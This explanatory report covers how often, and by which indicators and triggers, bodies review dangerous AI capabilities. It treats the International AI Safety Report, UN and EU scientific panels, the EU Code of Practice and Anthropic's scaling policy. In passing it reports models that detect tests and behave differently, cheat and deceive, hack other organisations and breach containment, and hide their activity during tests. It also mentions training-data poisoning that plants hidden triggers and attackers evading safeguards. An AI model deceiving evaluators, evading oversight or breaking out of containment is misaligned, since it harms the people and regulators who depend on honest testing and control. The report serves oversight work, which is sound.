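# Horizon scanning for dangerous AI capabilities: how often to review and which indicators to watch

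## What horizon scanning is and how a review cycle works

Horizon scanning systematically searches for early signs of developments that may become important, then filters and ranks the results. The UK Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to futures thinking and foresight* adds that the search should reach beyond the current parliamentary term, so that policymakers have time to prepare. Many fields use the method. POST's *Horizon Scan 2024*, written for the UK Parliament, covers subjects from crime to sport, and OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* draws on 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025.

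Governments, expert panels, independent evaluators and AI companies apply the same idea to artificial intelligence by periodically reviewing the evidence on whether AI systems are gaining dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone build a weapon, break into a computer network or automate AI research itself. They disagree about what to measure and how often to review it. A long gap between reviews leaves time for a danger to grow unseen, while reviewers who look every few weeks may change their minds over noise.

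Fields often start horizon scanning after something takes them by surprise. Conservation scientists run an annual scan, which Sutherland and Ockendon's *Conservation issues on the horizon* traces to the 2006 US State of the Union address. The address announced a biofuels programme, and the European Union followed with similar measures. Conservationists had not discussed the environmental harm, which became apparent only much later. The scan's organisers thought their field could have foreseen the issue if anyone had been looking.

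### Scanning, monitoring, forecasting and technology assessment

*Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice* (Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland, 2024) distinguishes exploratory scanning from issue-centred scanning. Exploratory scanners look for the unexpected by searching a wide range of sources for weak signals. *Module 3*, a government training manual from Policy Horizons Canada, defines weak signals as developments that have a low or unknown probability but could be highly disruptive. A weak signal may consist of one or two incidents, and people tend to dismiss it because it does not fit their plans.

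In issue-centred scanning, or monitoring, scanners gather further evidence on whether an already identified issue is growing. Wintle and colleagues describe an Australian system that searches news and research feeds for words such as "outbreak" and passes the results to registered experts. It found a report of oyster herpes virus on a British farm that had bought used equipment from an affected farm in France, and the Australian government began to decontaminate all used aquaculture equipment on arrival. Such a search depends on knowing the right words. Similarly, a test of hacking skill can show that AI systems are getting better at hacking, but it cannot reveal a danger that nobody has written a test for.

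Forecasting extrapolates trends, assuming continuity or a set of expected events. Eionet's *Foresight Dictionary*, a glossary from Europe's environmental information network, calls the future it projects "surprise-free". Technology assessment starts from a technology already on the agenda. GAO's *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021), from the audit office of the US Congress, defines it as a thorough and balanced analysis of how an innovation interacts with society, the environment and the economy, including indirect and delayed effects. GAO may include policy options in such a study, but it doesn't recommend any of them. A review of AI danger usually mixes these activities, and it helps to know which activity each part of a report comes from.

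### The steps of a cycle

The organisers first set the scope: the guiding question, the breadth of the field, how many years ahead to look, who takes part and who will use the result. A trial search can show that the scope is wrong. The US Forest Service began one scan with the scope "natural resources and the environment", found this unmanageable and narrowed it to forests.

Panel members then search by reading papers, reports and news, going to conferences and questioning their colleagues. *The Futures Toolkit*, a manual from the Government Office for Science, suggests that each scanner write up one finding a week on a single page, so that ten people produce about 60 in six weeks. Software covers far more text, but people still do much of this work because, according to *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa*, experts can reach information that is not yet online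 and recognise issues too new to have established keywords.

The organisers then merge duplicates, drop issues outside the scope and try to bring the rest to a comparable breadth. Wintle, Boehm and colleagues (2017), in *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, warn that a very broad issue tends to outscore a specific one because it contains many smaller issues, even though it is usually well known already and too vague to guide a decision. They therefore gave their panel an example at five levels of breadth. "Dual-use research", meaning research that can serve both benefit and harm, was too broad, and a single symposium on one type of it was too narrow. Changing regulation of experiments that give organisms new functions was about right.

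The panel then scores the issues, discusses the best of them and scores again. Follow-up after publication is a separate job. Other people, using other methods, usually decide which issues to act on. Organisers rarely check how their issues turned out, although the conservation scan's organisers did so for their first list ten years later.

### The Delphi method

The double scoring comes from the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, developed from the 1950s onwards. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) presented it as a way to get the most reliable consensus from a group of experts. A coordinator sends every expert the same questions, and each answers alone. The coordinator then sends back a summary of the answers, without names, and the experts answer again after considering it. After the last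 round, the coordinator takes a statistic, often the median, as the group's answer.

All this guards against three problems with group meetings that Dalkey (1969) described in *The Delphi Method*. The person who talks most sways the group, although how much people talk has little to do with how much they know. Much of the discussion serves the members' own interests instead of helping to solve the problem, and people give in to the majority.

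One reason to use the median is that it is always at least as close to the truth as half of the individual answers. If the true answer is above the median, at least half of the answers are at or below the median, and each of those is at least as far from the truth as the median is. The same argument applies in reverse if the true answer is below it.

*Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reports experiments on whether a second round of estimates improves on the first. Groups of 11 to 30 university students gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 almanac-type questions. More often than not, anonymous feedback made the group's estimate more accurate and face-to-face discussion made it less accurate. Opinions converged mainly between the first round and the second, which may be why many panels stop at two.

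Students guessing at almanac facts face a very different task from experts judging a technology that barely exists, because almanac answers can be checked. When a panel converges on an emerging danger, it has only its own agreement to go by, and its members may share a mistake. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, another RAND publication, concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and useful at most as an informal exercise.

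Horizon scanners also depart from the original design by holding a workshop between the two private scorings, even though this kind of discussion did badly in Dalkey's experiments. They do this because panellists need to learn facts about unfamiliar issues from one another, and a table of medians doesn't contain those facts. To limit the harm from open discussion, they keep the scores confidential and withhold the name of whoever proposed an issue. The student experiments do not settle whether this compromise works. *The Futures Toolkit* allows three to six months for a full Delphi exercise with 12 to 16 experts, so a body that wants a fresh judgement every month needs a lighter process.

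### A worked example: the conservation scan for 2026

In *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues report each step of the seventeenth annual scan and how many issues remained after it. Their panel had 26 members from science, conservation practice and policy. Together the members consulted an estimated 700 people, and each submitted two to five issues, which produced 96 candidates.

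A development that no panellist or contact has come across never enters the list to be scored, and nobody can count how many are missed this way. More than a tenth of the people consulted came from outside Europe, North America, Australia, New Zealand and Japan, but most of the world was still thinly covered. After the tenth scan, Sutherland and Ockendon admitted that they had particularly struggled to find people with a good grasp of the wide range of new technologies.

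The organisers then set aside six issues about the current upheaval in funding, because everyone in the field already knew about them and the panel was looking for things that people did not know. They also merged two pairs of duplicates, leaving 88 issues. The funding issues were still important, and Sutherland and colleagues describe record global cuts and discuss the consequences in their conclusion.

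In the first round, each panellist privately scored all 88 issues from 1 to 1000 on novelty and on potential impact over the next five to ten years. The organisers handed out the list in three different orders, because people tire as they score, and converted the scores to ranks. This round eliminated more issues than any other, and most of those never reached the workshop. An important issue can be lost at this stage if its summary is poor or if only one panellist understands it.

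A further rule removed issues that more than 55% of the panel had heard of, and three met that description. Panellists could argue for keeping a well-known or low-ranked issue, and they kept one this way. The organisers also replaced an issue that raised ethical concerns and one that an earlier scan had covered, and 35 issues went forward. Wintle and colleagues found that without a rule about familiarity, panels drift towards important issues that everyone already knows. The same rule would do harm in a review of AI, because it would exclude AI-assisted cyberattacks, which any panel has heard of, however much worse they became. A body that wants to follow known dangers as well as find new ones has to monitor the known ones alongside the scan.

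Twenty-three panel members attended the September 2025 workshop in person and three joined online. Each had looked into four or five issues that someone else had submitted. The panel discussed the issues one at a time and scored each issue again at the end of its discussion. The 15 with the highest median ranks made up the published list. Two submissions that panellists had prepared with generative AI got extra scrutiny, and neither made the list.

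This last step eliminated twenty issues. The organisers rank by the median rather than the mean to reduce bias, since one enthusiast can raise a mean. But the median can also miss strong support from a minority. If ten of the 26 panellists put an issue first and the other 16 put it in the middle, its median rank is in the middle. Early evidence of a danger may well divide a panel this way, alarming a few people and leaving the rest unmoved. Wintle and colleagues suggest calculating how far the scorers agree, because a combined score can hide a split.

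The list appeared online on 2 December 2025, according to Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025), about three months after the workshop. The exercise is cheap, with an annual budget of £9,000 around the time of the tenth scan.

### The vocabulary, on a test of help with cyberattacks

Suppose an expert panel advises a government on whether AI systems can help unskilled people carry out cyberattacks. An evaluator gives untrained volunteers the newest AI system and asks them to attempt 40 simulated break-ins into computer networks. The share they complete is the panel's *indicator*, something observable that the panel tracks because it thinks the figure shows how close the danger is. The panel has announced that it will call for action if the volunteers complete half or more, so half is the *threshold*.

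The panel publishes on 1 January and 1 July, so its *cadence*, the interval between reviews, is six months. Writing and checking take a month, so the July report covers evidence only up to 1 June, its *coverage date*. A company might release a system that enables the volunteers to pass the threshold. If it does so on 31 May and the evaluator tests the system that day, the July report will include the result, a month after the release. If the release comes on 2 June, the government will not learn of the result until the January report, seven months later.

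That wait is the *detection delay*, the time from when a threshold is crossed to when the reviewers recognize it, counted here to the day they publish. With a review cadence C and a lag L from coverage date to publication, the delay ranges from L to L + C. If a crossing is equally likely on any day, the average delay is L + C/2, or four months for this panel. Reviewing every three months would cut the average to two and a half months. Even constant review would not bring it below one month unless the panel also wrote faster, and slow testing would lengthen all of these delays.

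The panel could also adopt a *trigger*, an event or measured change that starts a review regardless of the calendar. For example, it might meet whenever a new system beats the previous best by five break-ins. It might then publish an *off-cycle update*, a partial review between two scheduled ones. Another option is a *living review*, a literature review whose editors continually search for new research and revise the text instead of publishing new editions.

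A *false alarm* is a finding that a threshold has been crossed when it has not. This can happen by luck alone. Suppose the volunteers' true success rate with a new system is 45%, which is below the threshold, and the 40 attempts are independent. There is still about a 30% chance that they will succeed in 20 or more. *Stability* is the degree to which successive reviews keep the same judgement unless the facts have changed. The panel's judgements lack stability if it announces a crossing in July and withdraws it in January, although the systems are no different.

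For earlier warning, the panel might watch for a *precursor* (some authors say "canary"), a lesser capability that it expects to appear first, such as spotting known flaws in a program's code. If AI systems master that in March and the full break-ins the following January, the precursor has given ten months of *lead time*, the time between an indicator's signal and the arrival of the danger. A test reaches *saturation* when it no longer distinguishes one system from another, for example because volunteers complete 39 or 40 break-ins with every new system. The *time horizon* is an indicator with no fixed top score. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. Evaluators must, however, keep supplying longer tasks to measure it.

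### When to look and what to look at

An organisation that reviews AI danger has to choose when to look and what to look at. Saylor Academy's *The Scanning Process*, a teaching text for business students, lists ad hoc scanning (prompted by a crisis or special request), regular scanning (done on a schedule) and continuous scanning, and notes that an organisation can combine them. A fixed set of indicators gives figures that reviewers can compare over time, but only for dangers that someone has already imagined. An open search can find other dangers, though it doesn't produce a number on which to set a threshold. The choices of when and what to review constrain each other, since a panel gains little from meeting every month if its indicator takes a year to change.

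## The case for reviews on a fixed calendar

The simplest way to schedule reviews is to set their dates in advance. A panel reviews the evidence up to a cutoff date, publishes its findings, and starts on the next edition whether or not anything dramatic has happened. The International AI Safety Report is the best-known AI review that works this way. It synthesizes published research on what the most capable AI systems can do, what risks they pose, and how to manage them.

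### How the International AI Safety Report comes about

The report began at the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where 30 nations agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Britain, as host, commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to deliver it. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), Britain will provide the secretariat until the project has a long-term international home. The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change inspired the project, according to *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), an announcement from Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded.

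Bengio's team took six months to produce the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), an interim version. The first full edition came out on 29 January 2025 and the second on 3 February 2026, each shortly before an international AI summit.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) credits more than 100 experts, although a team of more than 30 wrote it. Planning ran from February to July 2025, and the writers considered evidence published before December. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. The team then sent a consolidated draft to an Expert Advisory Panel, a group of mostly academic senior advisers, and reviewers from 48 companies and civil society organisations. These included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products the report assesses.

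The Expert Advisory Panel gives the report its international standing. Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations nominated its members. They offer technical feedback, the writers decide how to use it, and Bengio, as chair, has final responsibility. The report recommends no policies, which makes it easier for governments that want different policies to back it.

### Time to argue and editions to compare

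This process is slow because people have to read and answer one another. Specialists can correct a chapter before the nominees see the full text, and the nominees can object while the writers still have time to make changes. Although a long review can still reach a wrong judgement, it gives people with opposed interests a chance to contest the text, so a minister who dislikes a finding can't easily dismiss it as the opinion of one laboratory or one country.

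Regular editions also give readers a baseline. Both full editions cover what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and what can reduce them, and each section of the second edition describes what has changed since the first. In programming, for example, the second edition reports that AI agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Bengio told the news site Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*) that several concerns had been "only theoretical" until that year. Researchers had since found early signs of deception and cheating in some of the most capable models.

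People who follow AI from day to day can lose sight of how much it has changed. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl argue in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that getting used to each advance makes it hard to keep an accurate sense of how fast AI is improving. Their example is "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. In January 2025 these were a recent development with uncertain implications, and by October millions of people used them daily and took them for granted. Comparing AI with a written record each year is one way to correct for this.

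The comparison works only if the measure stays the same. In their October article, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported that the best systems could complete software tasks of over two hours with a 50% success rate. The February edition's figure of half an hour uses a stricter standard of success. A reader who missed the difference would conclude that AI had become much worse between October and February. The second edition is also limited to risks that arise from the most advanced systems, so it does not update the first edition's chapters on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment.

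### Who takes part

A fixed calendar gives governments time to nominate people and gives those people a standing role. Nobody could assemble a review panel from scratch in the week after an alarming discovery. The United Nations set up its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by a resolution of 26 August 2025, and the panel published its first report ten months later.

The UN General Assembly's resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides for a panel of 40 members who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, UN employees cannot join, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel must produce one summary report a year. It may add thematic briefs when it thinks they are needed, and its co-chairs discuss its work with the General Assembly up to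 twice a year. Its mandate excludes military AI, so the annual report will omit some of the dangers that governments worry about most.

The panel presents each annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting. It released the first, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Dialogue opened in Geneva. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes that Dialogue as the first international AI forum in which all 193 UN member states took part. The next report is due for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The panel covers a much wider field than the International AI Safety Report does, including education, culture, human rights and child safety, and Bengio's team narrowed its scope partly to complement the UN's work. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel,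 so the two reviews are not fully independent.

In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) doubt that the arrangement has yet earned the panel special trust. Member states appoint the members, and the reports must be ready for the Dialogue, which follows a political calendar the panel does not control. They want the panel to itemise its funding and its members' interests, and to explain whether governments can filter what it publishes, though they do not allege that anyone has captured it. In September the panel partly answered them by stating that its findings need no UN review or approval.

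Their complaint about disagreement is harder to answer. The panel's mandate is to document both agreement and disagreement among scientists, but its first report presents a broad consensus and adds only that no member endorses every point. The main reason to give forty experts most of a year is to let them work out exactly where they differ and why. If the published text plays down those differences, readers wait longer for it without getting much of the benefit.

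A fixed calendar gives governments a regular chance to take part in reviews, but it can't make them do so, and participation can narrow from one edition to the next. The United States had a nominee on the advisory panel for the first International AI Safety Report but is not on the list for the second, even though Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are all American companies.

### Rules that change on known dates

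Companies have their own reason to want reviews on a fixed calendar when a review can change their legal duties. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives them one way to comply. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter issued a statement when the European Commission published the final text in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's online edition of the chapter, *Safety & Security Chapter*, includes the full statement.

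The chairs asked the Commission to review and update the chapter at regular intervals, "such as every 2 years", so that companies could predict when their obligations might change. Independent experts and other interested parties would contribute, though the reviews need not be as thorough as the original nine-month drafting process. The Commission could also make emergency changes with immediate effect, but only in very rare and exceptional cases. Between revisions, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules, would issue guidance on how to comply in light of new developments.

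The chairs proposed rewriting the rules every two years. That is a very long time in AI, but they also wanted people to watch the technology between revisions. Companies that sign the Code already undertake to keep assessing their models during that time. The chairs also asked for a technical foresight unit inside the AI Office, because they had seen its staff move from one urgent deadline to the next. It was "nobody's job", they wrote, to scan the frontier of AI development and work out what it meant for the Office. A regulator can learn something new every week without causing problems for companies, but they would struggle to comply if it rewrote its requirements that often.

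The AI Act also shows why rules need review even when nothing has gone wrong. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Only a handful of models exceeded this threshold when the Act passed. The chairs wrote their chapter for some 5 to 15 companies, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. Such a threshold becomes outdated gradually, so a review that waited for a specific event might never start.

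California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires the state's Department of Technology to review every year whether the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" still fit the technology, and to recommend changes. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to consider every year whether to amend the Act's lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses, and to evaluate the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that.

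### Starting without an alarm

A body that reviews the evidence only when something happens must first agree that something has happened, which can be the hardest part of the job with AI. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with stronger safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons. According to Bengio and colleagues, the companies could not prove the danger either. Officials could argue for months over whether such a result counts as crossing a threshold. A panel due to report in February can start work without settling that argument, and can describe the uncertainty properly.

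Those who see the evidence first may also have reasons not to share it. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary, and that some models can now distinguish a test from real use, so tests before release may miss a dangerous capability. If a review depends on an alarming test result, either problem could keep it from starting. A scheduled panel has to rely on many of the same tests, but it meets anyway and can consider the results alongside other evidence, such as reports from security firms and AI companies of criminals using AI in cyberattacks.

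A fixed date also makes reviews harder to put off for more urgent work. The AI Office's staff had no time to scan the frontier because something else was always due sooner. A report with its own deadline can compete with those other tasks for staff time.

### When a year is too long

The usual objection to reviews on a fixed calendar is that AI changes too much between editions, and the first *International AI Safety Report* ran into this problem before it was published. The writers finished on 5 December 2024. In the eight weeks before publication, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that were significantly stronger than any earlier model's on several of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. Bengio (2025) added a chair's note to the report, admitting that he had until recently thought a breakthrough on one of these tests was out of reach. He told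 readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote their risk assessments.

The second edition covered evidence up to the end of November 2025 and appeared about two months later, so the lag L is two months and the cadence C is twelve. Under the formula for detection delay, a development that just missed the first edition would wait up to 14 months for the second, and the average wait would be eight months. The formula does not account for how quickly the findings lose their value in that time.

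Supporters of a fixed calendar reply that a panel can publish shorter updates between scheduled reviews. Bengio's team did this twice in 2025 because, it said, the field was moving too fast for a single annual report. The first Key Update, published on 15 October, covered capabilities and their implications for risk. It reported that the leading systems could solve over 60% of a set of real software engineering problems, up from about 40% at the start of the year, and that models increasingly detected when someone was testing them and changed their behaviour.

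The *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) followed on 25 November and dealt with safeguards. It found that at least 12 companies had published frameworks for managing the most serious risks, more than double the number a year before. Skilled attackers could still get past a model's protections about half the time if they had ten attempts. As few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data could plant a hidden behaviour that a particular prompt would trigger.

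If a panel published one such update midway through every year and needed two months to write it, the average delay would fall from eight months to five. The actual updates shortened the delay less, because both came out within four months of the second edition. For example, an advance made in January 2025 did not reach the report's readers until October.

The reply is a good one, but Bengio and his co-writers concede a fair amount by accepting that a year is too long to wait for an account of what AI can do. Providing that account was a large part of the annual report's purpose. Their update was also already partly out of date when it was released. PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), the team's own press release, reports that the score on the software problems had risen from 60% to over 70% since the writers finalised the text.

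An update also goes through less of the process that gives the full report its authority. The second update had the same advisory panel and most of the same senior advisers, but its acknowledgements list only three other people who commented, while the full report lists dozens of organisations. This may well be enough for a short document on a single subject, but readers who want the news quickly have to accept somewhat less scrutiny.

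Interim publications also require a judgment that the fixed calendar was supposed to avoid. The Key Updates cover "critical developments", so someone has to judge which developments are critical and when there are enough of them to publish. The UN panel faced the same choice in its first summer. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that AI agents in a test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models, between May and July 2026. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some concealed their attempts to cheat in the test.

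The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was not due to publish its next annual report until May 2027, but it published a thematic brief on the incident on 21 September 2026, which it announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). According to the brief, three conditions for losing control of an AI system had come together outside a laboratory: a harmful goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. In February, the International AI Safety Report had concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. Both findings can be true, because the February report reserved the term for cases with no clear path to regaining control, and people did stop the agents at OpenAI. Even so, a government relying only on the February report would have had an outdated picture by July.

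The brief is evidence both for and against a fixed calendar. The panel could respond within about two months of the incident because its 40 members were already in place, with a mandate from the General Assembly. But it released an unedited version, in time for the annual gathering of world leaders in New York. The resolution that created the panel lets it write a brief whenever it considers one necessary, but gives no criteria for deciding when one is.

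## The case for reviews triggered by events

Supporters of event-based review want reviewers to decide in advance what should trigger a review, instead of case by case, as the UN panel did with the Hugging Face break-in. Reviewers would list the changes that could overturn their last judgement, watch for them, and begin a new review as soon as one happened.

The biggest advantage of reviews triggered by events is that they can finish before a danger reaches the public. A company knows when it plans to release a model, so a regulator can require it to complete its tests first. In the cyberattack example, the government could have to wait seven months to learn of a system released just after the coverage date, a delay it would avoid if the release itself required a review.

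Triggers also direct scarce experts to the models that have changed. A company may leave a model alone for months, then give it new tools and let it work unsupervised for hours. Retesting the unchanged model on schedule takes up people who could be examining a changed one. There are not many of them: the EU's AI Office has around 125 staff for all its work, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

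After an incident, reviewers can study a single case closely. In its brief on Hugging Face, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It also raised the more serious possibility that current training methods lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do. Qinghua Lu, a member of the panel, said that aviation and medicine learned to manage dangerous systems partly through incident reports, but warned that learning this way might not be enough for more capable agents.

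Triggers can shorten the detection delay even if they miss some threshold crossings. If they catch a share p of crossings at once and the rest wait for the next scheduled review, the average delay is L + (1 − p)C/2, where C is the review cadence and L is the publication lag. For the panel in the cyberattack example, triggers that catch 80% of crossings cut the average delay from four months to 1.6. The panel must keep its scheduled reviews to get this result, because without them it might never notice the other 20%.

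### What can start a review

*Training compute*, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, is the most common trigger in AI policy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives three reasons: established methods exist for measuring it, data centre operators may be able to verify it, and developers can estimate it before they build the model. A compute trigger can therefore start a review before there is a model to test.

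But compute is a poor guide to danger. It doesn't reflect how widely people use a model. Developers also increasingly spend compute on inference, the work a model does while answering, so a model can become more capable without further training. Compute thresholds also become outdated, as the EU's has. The California report advises against using compute alone.

A *development stage* can also trigger a review. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies notify the government before they begin a frontier training run. As risks rise, regulators could ask for a risk assessment then, much as they require safety cases for nuclear power plants, and the run might eventually need their approval. Such runs are expensive and need a lot of planning, so a company should be able to give notice. But the assessment has to rely on forecasts of what the model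 will be able to do.

At *release*, testers can examine a finished model, and a regulator can still keep it off the market. An *incident* provides evidence from real use, though sometimes only after people have been harmed. An *expert alert* depends on someone's judgement, so it can cover a danger that nobody has written a rule for.

### The assessment duties in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice combines most of these triggers. Companies that sign its safety chapter (reproduced by the Future of Life Institute) commit to both light and full assessments.

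Under Measures 1.1 and 1.2, each company chooses trigger points for lighter evaluations and justifies them in its safety framework, its document on managing severe risks. It can base these points on elapsed time, training compute, development stage, user access, inference compute or the tools available to the model. The lighter evaluations continue throughout the model's life and don't have to meet the Code's standards for full ones. For example, a company might run an automated hacking test each time training compute doubles. If the score jumped, the company would widen the assessment or begin a full evaluation.

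A company must complete a full assessment before it places a model on the EU market. It identifies the severe risks, estimates how likely and serious each is, and decides whether they are acceptable, allowing for a safety margin. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that every company must cover: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. The company may reuse any part of an earlier assessment that still holds.

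The company then gives the AI Office a Model Report that justifies the release and states the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Measure 7.6 requires the company to update the report if one of those conditions occurs, if the model's capabilities or use change materially, or if there is new evidence that the original tests were unsound. A serious incident or near miss can also require an update, even if it involved a similar model from another company.

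Measure 1.3 applies the same idea to the framework. A company must reassess its framework if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework has become inadequate or that staff are not following it. The reassessment must also cover how the company expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months.

| What happens | What the company must do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| It places a model on the market | Complete a full assessment and submit a Model Report | Before release, though the full report may come up to 15 business days late if the AI Office trusts the company's good faith and has an interim report |
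| It deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its safety case | Repeat the full assessment and update the report | Before the change reaches the market |
| It learns of other grounds for an update, such as an incident | Repeat the full assessment and update the report | Within "a reasonable amount of time" |
| Nothing, but the model is among its most capable on the market | Repeat the full assessment and update the report | At least every six months, with exceptions |
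| Nothing | Reassess the framework | Every 12 months, counted from the model's release |

The "reasonable" time limit is the loosest, although it covers some of the most urgent cases, where people are already using a model that may no longer be safe. After confirming an update, the company has five business days to give the AI Office access.

Incident reports have firmer deadlines. A company must send a first report within two days if its model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days if it led to a serious cybersecurity breach, within 10 for a death, and within 15 for other serious harm. These deadlines count from the day the company learns of its model's involvement, so if AI agents hide their activity well, the company can report a break-in months after it happened and still meet the five-day deadline.

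### The EU Scientific Panel and its alerts

Under the Code, companies start most reviews. The AI Act's Scientific Panel gives outsiders a way to prompt one. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 experts on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms (Future of Life Institute, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). They must be independent of AI providers.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) lets any member of the scientific panel start preparing a "qualified alert". A simple majority, 31 of the 60 members, must then vote to issue it. The panel needs reason to suspect either that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that it meets the criteria for the AI Act's extra duties. The panel must set out the facts and its reasons, but it doesn't have to show that harm has occurred.

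Within two weeks, the AI Office must either launch measures, such as demanding information or evaluating the model, or close the alert. The two weeks begin only when the alert is complete, and the Office can delay that by asking for more information. Under Article 90 of the Act, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert. The panel can therefore force a fairly quick decision, but not an investigation.

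Members may also struggle to get evidence. The panel can ask the Commission to demand a company's documents, but a third of the panel's members must authorise the request and the AI Office can refuse it. Even the Office can have trouble getting access to a model. The New Indian Express reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos after US export control orders.

The panel soon had a real case to consider. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations during tests. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reports that both companies told the Commission before telling the public. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, convened a special meeting of the panel. The European Commission lists the meeting's subjects as loss-of-control incidents, how well people can monitor models,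 and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Virkkunen also cited incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators.

The panel then helped the AI Office write questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. The questions covered every case in which a model had breached containment, any effects in the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen said the Office had sent its specific questions about the incidents on 6 November.

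The special meeting took place ten weeks after Anthropic's disclosure, and those questions went out four weeks later. That is slow for an approach whose main advantage is speed. But the circumstances were unusual. The Commission had been able to enforce these rules only since August, and the panel was so new that on 23 November its members were still deciding the scope of their first projects.

### Coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities

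A discovery also has to reach people who can act on it. A June 2024 proposal describes how this could work in the United States through coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities, which are AI abilities that could seriously threaten public safety but may also help defenders. The idea comes from cybersecurity, where researchers who find a flaw in a program often tell its maker privately, so the maker can fix it before criminals learn of it.

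Under the proposal, anyone who found such a capability, inside or outside an AI company, would report it to a coordinator in the US government. Some reports would be compulsory and others voluntary. The coordinator would pass the important ones to "defenders", chiefly government agencies responsible for a particular risk, but also AI companies and firms that supply computing power. This would give the defenders as much time as possible to prepare before the public found out. For example, if a company discovered before release that its model could break into industrial control systems, the agencies could use the model to find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure first.

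This kind of trigger can pick up a finding that scheduled tests weren't designed to detect. In one of the proposal's scenarios, an improvement to an open-source biological design tool makes pathogens meaningfully easier to design. Reviews timed to company releases might miss that improvement.

The scheme's weak point is deciding what to report. Many of the experts interviewed for the proposal thought that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Companies that feared liability might report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, while those unsure of their legal protection might report nothing. Better definitions would help with both problems, although very exact ones could exclude the unexpected discoveries that make the scheme attractive.

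### When no single change is large enough

A model can become dangerous through many small improvements, such as better instructions, new tools and extra training, none of which would justify a review on its own. Anthropic's policy before 2026 shows how a company can allow for this.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed this way. A model qualified if its effective compute, which counts gains in efficiency as well as raw computation, had grown at least fourfold, or if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time for these improvements because it had no good way to measure their effect. Its Responsible Scaling Officer could also order an assessment at any time. If none of these conditions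 applied, the policy required no further testing.

The choice of baseline affects when a fourfold increase in effective compute triggers a review. If each new model has 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before, the fourth step brings the total increase since the last full assessment to a factor of about 5.1, which triggers a review. Had Anthropic compared each model only with its immediate predecessor, steps of this size would never have triggered one.

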